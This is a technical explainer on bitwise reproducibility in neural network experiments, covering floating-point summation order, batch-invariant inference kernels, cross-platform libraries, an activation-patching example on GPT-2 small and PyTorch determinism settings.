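# Bitwise reproducibility of neural network experiments that use autograd and forward hooks

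## What it means for an experiment to be bitwise reproducible

An experiment on a neural network is bitwise reproducible when a second run returns the same bits as the first. A computer stores each number as a string of zeros and ones, usually 16 or 32 of them, and all of them must match, including the last binary digits of a result that a paper would round to two decimals. A claim of bitwise reproducibility needs a stated scope, such as one machine or one build of the software. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) treats identical bits as a reasonable expectation in most cases where one researcher reruns another's computation, and allows an accepted range of variation where the numerical analysis justifies it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends exact replay for audits and for bisection, the search for the change that introduced a bug.

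### Networks, passes and hooks

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. In the forward pass, an input goes through the chain from start to end. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights (numbers set during training), adds a vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. The backward pass starts from a single output number and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the last layer to the first. This gives the gradient, which is the rate at which that output would change with each weight or intermediate value. Autograd is the part of a framework such as PyTorch that records the operations of the forward pass and computes gradients from the record.

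Each operation runs as one or more kernels, small programs that usually execute on a GPU in thousands of parallel threads. Many operations are reductions, which combine many numbers into one. A matrix multiplication, for example, consists of many sums. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last bits of the result.

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes in plain language. The model splits text into tokens, maps each token to a vector and refines the vectors in a stack of blocks. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, and the activations at one position across the layers form the residual stream. A final step turns the last vector into one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. Normalising the logits gives the probabilities of the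 next token.

Interpretability researchers try to establish how a model gets from prompt to output. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish what a model represents, which researchers can study by reading activations, from what it uses, which they can study only by intervening. In the standard intervention, activation patching, researchers copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the output shifts toward that of the first run.

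Both reading and patching usually go through a forward hook, a user function that the framework calls after a module (a layer or other building block) runs. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the reference entry for hooks that apply to all modules, the function receives the module's input and output. The output stays the same unless the function returns a value, which then replaces it.

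### What has to be fixed

It helps to write an experiment as a function:

y = F(inputs, weights, code, settings, software build, hardware, seeds)

The breakdown is close to that of Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, who counts data, the researchers' own code, the experiment's configuration, the supporting software and the hardware among the parts of a machine-learning experiment. Leave any one argument free and the output can change:

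- Inputs include the order and grouping of the data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that changing the number of parallel workers gives a different batch order in conventional data loaders. A lab that moves from eight GPUs to four may train on the same corpus in a different sequence.
- Weights differ between two trainings of one recipe. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, retrained a set of sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into candidate features) under stricter settings. The new weights differed from the old, and some of the reported counts moved with them.
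- Code can change a result even where the algebra does not. In 32-bit arithmetic (0.5 + 10⁹) − 10⁹ gives 0, while 0.5 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) gives 0.5.
- Settings often hide in defaults. The optimiser in Bal's training runs had a default option that processes many tensors together, and switching it off changes the order of accumulation.
- The software build is more specific than the version number. Bal compared the Windows and Linux packages of PyTorch 2.13.0 for CPUs, which come from different compilers and contain different versions of a mathematics library. They round differently in the last bit, every time.
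- Hardware matters for numbers very close to zero, among other things. Apple GPUs replace such numbers with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, as Donaghy and colleagues report. An intermediate value of 10⁻⁴⁰ survives on one machine and vanishes on the other.
- Seeds start the pseudo-random generators that shuffle data and initialise weights. Change the seed from 0 to 1 and a new network starts from different weights.

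Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce an experiment's random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues note that one seed produces three different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each platform has its own generator. Copying a generator's entire internal state is a stronger measure, because the state can hold far more than a seed. The state of the Mersenne Twister, a common generator, consists of 624 integers and an index. But Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, tried copying the state across four Python libraries and found that PyTorch's version of another generator, Philox, could not reproduce the reference sequence.

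The equation also omits the order in which GPU threads add to a shared memory cell. With atomic adds, this order depends on when each thread arrives, and researchers don't record it. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, a library for bit-level reproducibility, list two similar sources of variation: libraries that time several algorithms and keep the fastest, and servers that group incoming requests according to load. Two runs can therefore agree on all seven listed arguments and still return different bits. Run-to-run determinism means that none of these factors affects the output, that is, F is a function of the listed arguments.

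A pinned environment is a recorded and fixed combination of hardware, driver, libraries and settings. For published work, the National Academies recommend sharing the input data, the methods (ideally in executable form) and the computing environment, including operating system, hardware architecture and library dependencies. A description such as "PyTorch, seed 42" omits most of this information. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms, and states that CPU and GPU results may differ even with identical seeds.

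### Four meanings of "reproducible"

The vocabulary is a mess. The National Academies found that some disciplines use "reproducible" for what others call "replicable", and the reverse. The computing society ACM used to be on one side of this divide and is now on the other: ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) simply swapped its two definitions. It is safer to say what has to match. Four different things go by the name:

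1. The same bits on the same machine. This is run-to-run determinism.
2. The same bits on other machines. Donaghy and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both reserve the word "reproducibility" for this.
3. The same numbers within a tolerance. Bal's code repository promises byte-identical files only in one pinned environment. On any other platform it promises numbers within a relative error of 10⁻⁴, and threshold-sensitive counts within one.
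4. The same conclusion from new data or new seeds. The National Academies use "replicability" for consistent results from newly collected data. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) divides this ground into statistical replicability, which asks whether a result holds under statistically identical conditions, and conceptual replicability, which asks whether it holds under conceptually identical ones.

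Run-to-run determinism implies none of the other three. Bal's two PyTorch builds show that it does not imply reproducibility across machines, since each build reproduces its own results but the two builds' results always differ.

A deterministic experiment often gives similar results on another machine, but determinism does not ensure this. The continuous measurements in Bal's comparison agreed to four decimal places. But if a network's initial weights are drawn from the same seed on a CPU and on a GPU, each device will repeat its own draw exactly, while the two sets of weights will not agree within any useful tolerance. Thresholds cause milder disagreements. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its best match in the autoencoder reached a cosine similarity of 0.90. One feature was so close to this threshold that a deliberately degraded autoencoder had 18 recovered features on Linux and 19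 on Windows.

A bitwise reproducible experiment can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Bertrand and colleagues cite an experiment by David Picard in which changing only the seed moved a model's accuracy by nearly 2% in the worst case. A 1% improvement measured with a single seed may therefore be due to the seed, even if every rerun gives the same bits. The choice of method can also change the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that matter for recalling facts, and compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. The peak in the patching effect was two to five times higher when they added random noise to the subject than when they swapped in a similar subject. With a fixed seed, either version could rerun identically, including the noise. The National Academies point out that code with a bug can also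 produce identical results on every run.

Gundersen goes further and argues that having other people run the same program on the same hardware has "little if any value", because only the person running it has changed. This is about right if the aim is to gather evidence for a hypothesis, but it understates how useful exact reruns are for diagnosing problems. Bertrand and colleagues describe a researcher whose training runs mostly end between 91% and 94% accuracy, except for one at 74%. Unless the researcher can repeat the bad run exactly, they have no systematic way to tell whether the data order, the initial weights or some other random element caused it.

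A conclusion can be reproduced without identical bits. In the better of Bal's two main autoencoders, 2 of 22 features had a near-perfect geometric match that never became active when the feature was present. Retraining produced different weights throughout, but the count was again 2 of 22.

### A patching experiment on GPT-2 small

A concrete case makes the possible failures easier to locate. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 blocks and 768 numbers in each residual-stream vector. It remains a common test subject: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) captured its residual stream at a hook point on 300 prompts. The task there was indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had studied in the same model. Take two prompts that differ in one name:

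- Prompt A: "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to"
- Prompt B: "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to"

The natural next word is "Mary" for A and "John" for B. The experiment then has four steps.

1. Run the model on A. A forward hook on the sixth block stores that block's output.
2. Run the model on B without any intervention and keep the logits.
3. Run the model on B again. This time a hook replaces the 768 numbers at the position of the changed name with the stored numbers from A.
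4. Compute the logit difference of the patched run, and have autograd compute its gradient with respect to the patched activation.

The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, here LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John). It should be positive on A and negative on B. Zhang and Nanda express the effect of a patch as a fraction:

effect = (LD of patched run − LD of B) / (LD of A − LD of B)

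A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour on A. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this metric most, partly because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, and partly because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. The gradient gives the slope of the logit difference along each of the 768 numbers. Researchers use these slopes to estimate the effects of many patches without running each one.

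The experiment is tiny, and its bits could still change in a number of places:

- The batch. Running A and B together rather than separately can send the work to a different implementation, because libraries may choose one by batch size, as Xie and colleagues explain.
- The loaded weights. By default TransformerLens, a hook-based interpretability library, ensures that the residual stream and the logits have mean zero, as Heimersheim and Nanda mention. This changes the stored activation and every logit, although in exact arithmetic it leaves the logit difference alone.
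- Random draws. GPT-2 contains dropout, which zeroes randomly chosen values during training. If the researcher forgets to switch the model to evaluation mode, each run draws a new pattern. A study that samples its prompts needs a seed for those too, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* fixed its prompt generator's seed at 42.
- The matrix multiplications in every block, whose order of addition depends on the library and the hardware.
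- The attention step, in which each position reads from earlier ones. PyTorch has four interchangeable implementations and does not guarantee matching bits between them.
- The hook, which may store the activation at a lower precision or keep a reference to memory that later code overwrites.
- The backward pass. PyTorch lists all four attention implementations as deterministic in the forward direction, but three of them as nondeterministic by default in the backward direction.

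A rerun on the same GPU may match the first run in every logit but differ in the gradient. A researcher who compares only the logits would miss the difference.

A claim is confirmatory if the researcher tests it by a procedure and decision rule fixed before seeing the result. If someone patches each of the 12 blocks in turn and reports the one with the largest effect, that claim is exploratory. Heimersheim and Nanda use "exploratory" for finding a circuit (the set of components behind a behaviour) and "confirmatory" for verifying it afterwards, without requiring a rule fixed in advance.

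## Why the same calculation can give different last bits

Rounding and the order of additions explain most of the ways the bits could change in the GPT-2 patching experiment. We can work out from the arithmetic when the order matters, but whether a program changes the order depends on how its kernels work.

### Rounding in float32 and bfloat16

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, and represents ±1.m × 2^e, where m is the string of mantissa bits. Float32 and bfloat16, two of the most common formats in deep learning, both have 8 exponent bits, so they cover about the same range. But bfloat16 has only 7 mantissa bits, as *Rounding Errors of FP16 and its impact in Machine Learning* notes, compared with 23 for float32, so it can represent far fewer numbers in that range.

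Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, and the format has no way to store 257. The processor must choose 256 or 258. The usual rule, which AWS's *Neuron Rounding Modes* calls the most common one in machine learning, takes the nearest number and breaks ties in favour of the one whose last bit is 0. That is 256, so the position of the brackets changes the answer:

(1 + 256) − 256 = 256 − 256 = 0

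1 + (256 − 256) = 1 + 0 = 1

Float32 gives 1 both ways because its numbers near 256 are only 1/32,768 apart. But it has the same problem with larger numbers. Near 10⁹ they are 64 apart, which is why 0.5 disappeared in the earlier example with 10⁹.

GPUs reduce this effect. When they multiply bfloat16 matrices, they usually keep the running total in float32 and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, had to copy this step exactly to predict a GPU's output. The final rounding removes most differences between float32 totals but enlarges a few. For example, the float32 number 1 + 2⁻⁸ rounds to 1 in bfloat16, while the next larger float32 number rounds to 1.0078125, so a difference of about one part in 8 million becomes a difference of 0.8%.

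A short sum can give many different results depending on the order in which the numbers are added. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up in 64-bit arithmetic after each shuffle. The numbers were 1, 0.01, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives, so the exact sum is 0. They got 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

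### The error bound for a sum of n terms

Numerical analysts have a standard bound on how far a computed sum can be from the exact one. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, state it in this form:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ h · u · (1 + u)^h · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻⁸ in bfloat16. The height h is the largest number of additions any one term goes through. Adding n terms one after another gives h = n − 1. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, gives h = log₂ n, rounded up.

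For 4,096 terms in float32, the bound is about 0.02% of the summed magnitudes with sequential addition (h = 4,095) and about 0.00007% with pairwise addition (h = 12). In bfloat16, the pairwise bound is about 5%, but the sequential bound is over 100 million times the summed magnitudes. That is too large to be useful, which is a good reason to keep running totals in float32. These bounds describe the worst case. Hallman and Ipsen show that the error grows with √h instead of h if the rounding errors behave like random numbers with mean zero.

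The bound does not determine whether two runs will match, because it covers only one order of addition at a time. Two orders can both satisfy it and give either the same bits or different ones. Accuracy is also separate from reproducibility. Pairwise addition is usually more accurate than sequential addition, but a sequential sum in a fixed order returns the same bits every time, even if the result is inaccurate.

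The bound also scales with the magnitudes of the terms, while the sum may be small because positive and negative terms cancel. In the bfloat16 example, the magnitudes add up to 513 and the bound is about 4. The computed answer is off by 1, well within the bound, but the correct answer is 1, so the relative error is 100%.

### How a GPU adds many numbers

A GPU has many cores that work in parallel (132 on one version of NVIDIA's H100, according to Cankaya). The simplest way to add up 500 rows of numbers is to give each core whole rows, so that no core needs a result from another.

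With only one or two rows, this plan leaves most cores idle, so the kernel may split a row across several cores. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a 100-element vector, where five cores add 20 elements each and a final step adds the five subtotals in a fixed order.

Splitting a sum between cores changes the order of addition. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch has four rows, there is enough work without splitting, so one core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. If the numbers are 256, 1, 1 and 1, and each step is rounded to bfloat16, the result is 258 when the row is alone and 256 when it is in the batch of four. The exact sum is 259.

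Cores can also combine their subtotals with atomic adds. Each core adds its subtotal to a shared memory cell as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can change from run to run. If four cores add 256, 1, 1 and 1 to a bfloat16 cell, the cell ends at 256 when 256 is added first and at 260 when it is added last.

NVIDIA's CUB library offers both designs for sums, according to NVIDIA's *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (2026). By default, CUB adds in a fixed tree. Each thread adds its own elements, groups of threads combine their results, larger blocks of threads combine those, and a second kernel adds the block totals. If the programmer waives determinism, CUB uses atomic adds in a single kernel, which is typically faster, especially for small arrays.

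The fixed tree is as concurrent as the version with atomic adds, but it is deterministic from run to run. Each addition waits for two particular subtotals, so the order in which threads finish can affect when an addition happens but not which numbers it combines.

In tests, repeating a calculation under fixed conditions usually gave the same bits. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. Cankaya tested whole language models in two widely used packages, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without turning on any determinism settings. With the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size all fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. Some models with weights compressed to integers did vary between runs. Cankaya traced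 the variation to a decompression kernel that used atomic adds, and switching to a different kernel eliminated it.

### The case against "concurrency plus floating point"

The usual explanation for varying language-model outputs is that concurrent threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in an unpredictable order and can round differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) links the variation to parallel GPU computation in this way, and Thinking Machines Lab quote it as an example of the explanation they think is wrong.

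The argument starts from a repeated matrix product, which gave the same result every time even though it used floating-point numbers and a great deal of concurrency. The forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic adds, because kernels have enough independent rows to work on or can split a sum and combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. So a server that receives the same requests, grouped in the same way, computes exactly the same outputs.

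Individual users control only their own requests. The server groups all active requests into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects how kernels divide up their sums, which changes the last bits of every answer. The full set of requests determines the server's output, but the output still looks random to each user. Thinking Machines Lab point out that servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have this problem too.

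The property that these kernels lack is batch invariance. Zhao and colleagues define it formally. Let F_n be a kernel that processes a batch X of n inputs, and let F_n(X)_i be its output for input i. The kernel is batch-invariant if

xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j, for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j.

An ordinary matrix multiplication can give different results for the same row depending on how many other rows are multiplied with it. Thinking Machines Lab took a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, both filled with evenly spaced values from −1,000 to 1,000. They multiplied the first row of the first matrix by the second matrix, then multiplied the full matrices and took the first row of the result. The two results are mathematically equal, but the computed values differed by up to 1,669.25, and this maximum was the same on every run.

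The gap of 1,669 is large because the inputs are close to a worst case. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products whose magnitudes add up to about 2 billion. Nearly all of this cancels, and no entry ends up above about 1.7 million. The gap is less than a millionth of the 2 billion, and far below the sequential bound of about 500,000. The test shows that batch size changes the bits, but it is a poor guide to how much it changes them in a real network. PyTorch's documentation also warns that the first element of a batched matrix product may not be bitwise identical to the product computed on its own.

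Atomic adds can make inference nondeterministic. Cankaya found that they did so in a vLLM kernel for models with a certain kind of compression. Thinking Machines Lab's claim that atomic adds are completely uninvolved is therefore slightly too strong, though it holds up well for models without that compression. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also report in *LLM-42* that the kernels in a language model's forward pass do not use atomic reductions. In the backward pass, however, some common attention kernels do use atomic adds.

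Changing the batch size doesn't always change the result. Cankaya compared the results for the first prompt in a batch while varying the number and contents of the other prompts. When a model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the results no longer depended on batch size, apparently because the library used a single kernel. When the model generated text, adjacent batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical bits. The contents of the other prompts never affected the results.

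### How three operations lose and regain batch invariance

Operations that process each number separately, such as nonlinear functions, are normally batch-invariant. In a transformer running on one GPU, that leaves three operations with reductions, which Thinking Machines Lab covers in order of difficulty.

RMSNorm normalises each vector by dividing it by the square root of its mean squared value, which requires one sum per vector. With a large batch, the kernel can assign each vector to one core, and adding more vectors doesn't change how each core does its sum. With a small batch, an efficient kernel splits vectors across cores that would otherwise be idle, which can change the last bits of the result. The simplest remedy is never to split vectors, and the lost speed may be tolerable because small batches run quickly anyway. Alternatively, the kernel can use the same split at every batch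 size, which adds some unnecessary work on large batches.

**Matrix multiplication.** Kernels divide the output into tiles and assign each tile to one core. A 1,024 × 1,024 output with tiles of 128 × 128 has 64 tiles, so more than half of an H100's 132 cores would be idle. The library may then split the long sums inside each tile, a technique called split-K. It may also pick a different instruction for the tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix units, and these instructions can add numbers in different orders. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores. To prevent these variations, Thinking Machines Lab uses one tile size and one instruction for every shape. Their version was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, and the slowdown was larger on very small batches.

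Attention lets each token use information from earlier ones, whose intermediate results (called keys and values) the engine keeps in a cache. The sums run along the text, so they depend on how the engine splits the text as well as on the number of requests. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks (three plus two) if it handles the cached and new tokens separately, but four if it handles all 128 together. This changes the order of addition, so the last bits can differ. Writing the new keys and values into the cache first and then treating everything as one sequence avoids the problem.

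The problem is harder when the model generates text one token at a time, because there is so little parallel work that kernels have to split the sequence. The number of splits usually depends on how many cores need to be filled. Four splits divide 1,000 cached tokens into parts of 250. A busier server might use two splits, which moves the boundaries. Thinking Machines Lab fix the size of each part instead of the number of parts. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

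### The 1,000 completions

To see how much this affects generated text, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They generated 1,000 tokens each time at temperature zero, so the model always picked the token with the highest score. In principle all the answers should have been the same, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

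All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". No final text appeared more than 78 times, so most of the branching must have come later. A last-bit difference can change which token is chosen wherever the top two have nearly the same score, and the model then continues from a different text.

With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Because only the kernels changed, this is strong evidence that the earlier differences came from kernels whose results depend on batch size. The test is weak evidence of how often answers vary in general, since it covers one prompt and one model. A prompt with fewer near-ties between the most likely tokens would produce fewer variants.

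Batch invariance made inference substantially slower. On one GPU, the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short completions with vLLM's standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into speed, so further optimization could reduce the slowdown.

### Which engines have adopted batch-invariant kernels

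SGLang, an open-source inference engine, had a deterministic mode within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes 50-trial tests in which the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. At temperatures above zero, the deterministic mode replaces the usual random draw with one that depends only on the input and a seed. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower than the normal mode. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, lists six supported attention backends.

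vLLM has a similar mode, which users switch on with one environment variable. It is still in beta. The mode supports recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists tested models from many families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek. It also mentions a gap: when several GPUs share a model, tensors whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes can switch between two summing methods as the batch size changes.

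*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and describes batch invariance across the whole pipeline, from training to inference. The developers replaced cuBLAS throughout and wrote two attention kernels, one that keeps a sequence on a single core and another that spreads it over several cores but adds in exactly the same order. They call the overhead for generating text negligible.

Reinforcement learning has motivated much of this work because one engine generates text, another computes gradients on it, and small numerical differences between the two can destabilise training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a setup in which the two engines match bit for bit, and vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) brings shared batch-invariant kernels to another training framework, SkyRL.

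Most published slowdowns are much larger than DeepSeek's description suggests. Gond and colleagues measured a server with 11 active requests, and SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them even though only one needed a deterministic answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the modes of both engines on four GPUs with two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Measured by | Workload | Time relative to standard kernels |
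|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short completions, vLLM | 1.6× (first version 2.1×) |
| LMSYS | Batches of 256 requests, SGLang, average of two backends | 1.34× |
| vLLM | Reinforcement learning on Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4× |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, SGLang | 2.2× |
| Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | 4.6× |
| Xin and colleagues | Several loads, SGLang | 1.59× to 6.34× |
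| Xin and colleagues | Several loads, vLLM | 2.83× to 10.3× |

These numbers aren't comparable with each other, and the bottom four rows come from researchers who were presenting a faster alternative. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their largest gaps come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two comparisons with a stable queue, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as their system.

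Two of the alternatives assume that users don't need full batch invariance. Many kernels are position-invariant, meaning that an input produces the same output bits anywhere in the batch as long as the batch keeps its shape. Zhao and colleagues use this property by processing each prompt alone and then padding every generation step to the same batch size. With their method, a generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard kernels and 88.4 for batch-invariant ones. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast kernels, recheck it in windows of fixed shape, and roll back when a token doesn't match.

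Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the engine chooses a kernel based on the batch. Their system makes the whole engine batch-invariant by fixing a few of the values that determine this choice. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard engines. They also found that source code isn't enough to tell which kernels give identical bits. The order of addition can show that two kernels might differ, but finding out whether they do requires running them. On one model, 18 different settings of a kernel gave identical bits, while on another, changing the width of an attention tile altered 31 of 32 output log-probabilities.

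A switch labelled "batch-invariant" may not make results independent of the batch on every machine. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's original code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines, although they didn't test the model for which the developers had made the claim. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes one of vLLM's own tests, which compared a run that processed one token per step with a run that checked four at a time. The test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs with the mode turned on. The mode did better in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, which tried it on 55 cases picked because their safety or capability labels had changed before. Standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the changes, and the batch-invariant mode reproduced none.

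### RepDL and identical bits across platforms

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition on one kind of machine with one software build. RepDL, a library by Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research, is designed to produce identical bits on any CPU or GPU, so it must also handle differences that don't come from the order of addition. Functions such as the exponential and the logarithm have no single standard implementation, and two widely used mathematics libraries, from GNU and Intel, compute the logarithm with different precision. Some processors also give different results for 1/x when they use a fast built-in instruction for it.

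To make results reproducible, RepDL rounds each basic operation correctly, meaning that the operation returns the floating-point number the standard rounding rule picks for the exact result. There is only one such number, so every correct implementation returns the same bits. Sums of many terms have no comparable standard, so RepDL fixes the order of addition instead. It adds terms sequentially by default and offers pairwise addition under a separate function name.

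A library has to fix the order of operations in whole formulas as well as in sums. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a weight and adds a constant. Dividing the weight by the standard deviation first is algebraically equivalent but rounds differently. RepDL gives each version its own name. It also turns off compiler options that rearrange arithmetic, except for one that merges a multiplication and an addition into a single, more precise instruction.

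Xie and colleagues argue that sequential addition suits large layers, even on a parallel machine, because they have enough sums to keep the machine busy without splitting any of them. A layer of the image network ResNet-50 computes over 800,000 independent sums per image, while an A100 GPU has 6,912 arithmetic units to compute them. The argument is weaker for a language model that generates one token at a time. A layer in GPT-2 small with 768 outputs has only 768 sums per token, so most of the units would be idle. A 14-token prompt gives 10,752 sums, enough to fill the GPU. Sequential addition also has the weaker error guarantee, since h is n − 1.

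Xie and colleagues describe the slowdown as mild. RepDL's larger restriction is that it supports only float32. Lower-precision formats normally run on tensor cores, whose arithmetic is non-standard and varies between generations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that these units cut off low-order bits where the usual rule would round, and that NVIDIA doesn't officially document the details. According to Cankaya, the order of addition inside a single tensor-core instruction is fixed in the chip. Software can reorder the instructions but cannot change what happens inside one.

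RepDL and batch-invariant kernels therefore suit different cases. Like batch-invariant kernels, RepDL should produce sums that don't depend on batch size, since its summation order is the same for every shape. But most large language models run in bfloat16 or smaller formats, which, of the two, only batch-invariant kernels support. Those kernels aren't guaranteed to give the same results on other hardware. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude other GPU architectures, kernel versions, number formats and numbers of GPUs from their guarantee, and Xin and colleagues limit theirs to one deployment with one set of fixed values.

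*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces kernels that use one addition tree within and across GPUs, so the bits stay the same however many GPUs share a model. NVIDIA's CUB has an option that produces identical sums on different GPUs by grouping numbers by exponent before adding them. It increases the running time by 20% to 30% on large arrays and covers only reductions. Cankaya instead wrote a program that imitates each GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced intermediate results from several NVIDIA GPU models bit for bit, so a second lab could in principle check a result without owning the same GPU.

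The patching experiment on GPT-2 small usually needs much less. On one machine, a researcher can run every prompt at the same batch size and length, and standard forward kernels should then produce the same bits each time. Batch-invariant kernels become useful when the compared runs have different batch sizes or when the model runs on a shared server. If another lab needs to get the same bits on different hardware, RepDL's format restriction is not an obstacle, because GPT-2 small can run in float32.

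## The settings that make a PyTorch run deterministic, and their gaps

Many standard kernels return the same bits on every run, but researchers can rely on this only where PyTorch's developers guarantee it. The developers don't guarantee identical results across platforms, devices or releases. For runs that share all three, PyTorch's documentation describes settings that limit nondeterminism.

A new PyTorch release can change results even if the user's script stays the same. Version 2.12 changed how CPUs draw uniform and normal random numbers in 16-bit formats, so an old seed can give different numbers. It also moved several GPU matrix routines, including an eigenvalue solver, to a different library. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.14 on September 2, about two months after 2.13, so an unpinned installation goes out of date quickly.

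Upgrading PyTorch can also make a deterministic operation nondeterministic. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reports that some models stopped giving identical results across runs after an upgrade from 2.8 to 2.12. The user traced this to a new kernel for the gradient of the embedding layer, which maps tokens to vectors. The new kernel was nondeterministic for some tensor shapes. A developer replied that the team guarantees deterministic operations only after a call to `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. In the GPT-2 patching experiment, this kernel runs if the researcher computes gradients for all the weights, but not if they request only the gradient for the patched activation.

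### Seeds, hashes and data-loader workers

Three calls seed most of the random number generators in a script: `random.seed()` for Python, `np.random.seed()` for NumPy, and `torch.manual_seed()` for PyTorch on CPU and GPU. The NumPy call seeds only the global generator, and some libraries create their own NumPy generators, which need separate seeds.

Even with a fixed seed, the result of a random operation depends on how many draws came before it. PyTorch's `svd_lowrank`, which could find the main directions in a matrix of activations, uses random numbers, so two calls on the same matrix may give different answers, even though rerunning the script reproduces both. Resetting the seed before each call makes the two answers agree.

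None of these calls affects Python's string hashes, the integers Python uses to organise sets and look up dictionary keys. By default, Python picks a new random seed for them each time it starts, as Python's *Command line and environment* explains. A researcher who removes duplicate prompts with `list(set(prompts))` can therefore get a different prompt order, and different batches, on every run. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to an integer fixes the hashes, but only if the researcher sets it before Python starts.

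Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) needed this setting in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. They studied image classifiers that make every prediction through a layer of named concepts, and damaged the test images in ways that mimic faulty sensors. The random patterns of damage depended on hashes, so without a fixed hash seed they would have changed between runs even with every other generator seeded correctly.

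Data loaders can prepare batches in several worker processes, each with its own random generators. PyTorch reseeds its own generator in every worker. Its documentation recommends that each worker also run a short function at startup to seed the Python and NumPy generators from the worker's PyTorch seed. It also recommends giving the loader its own generator, so that an extra random draw elsewhere in the script doesn't change the shuffling.

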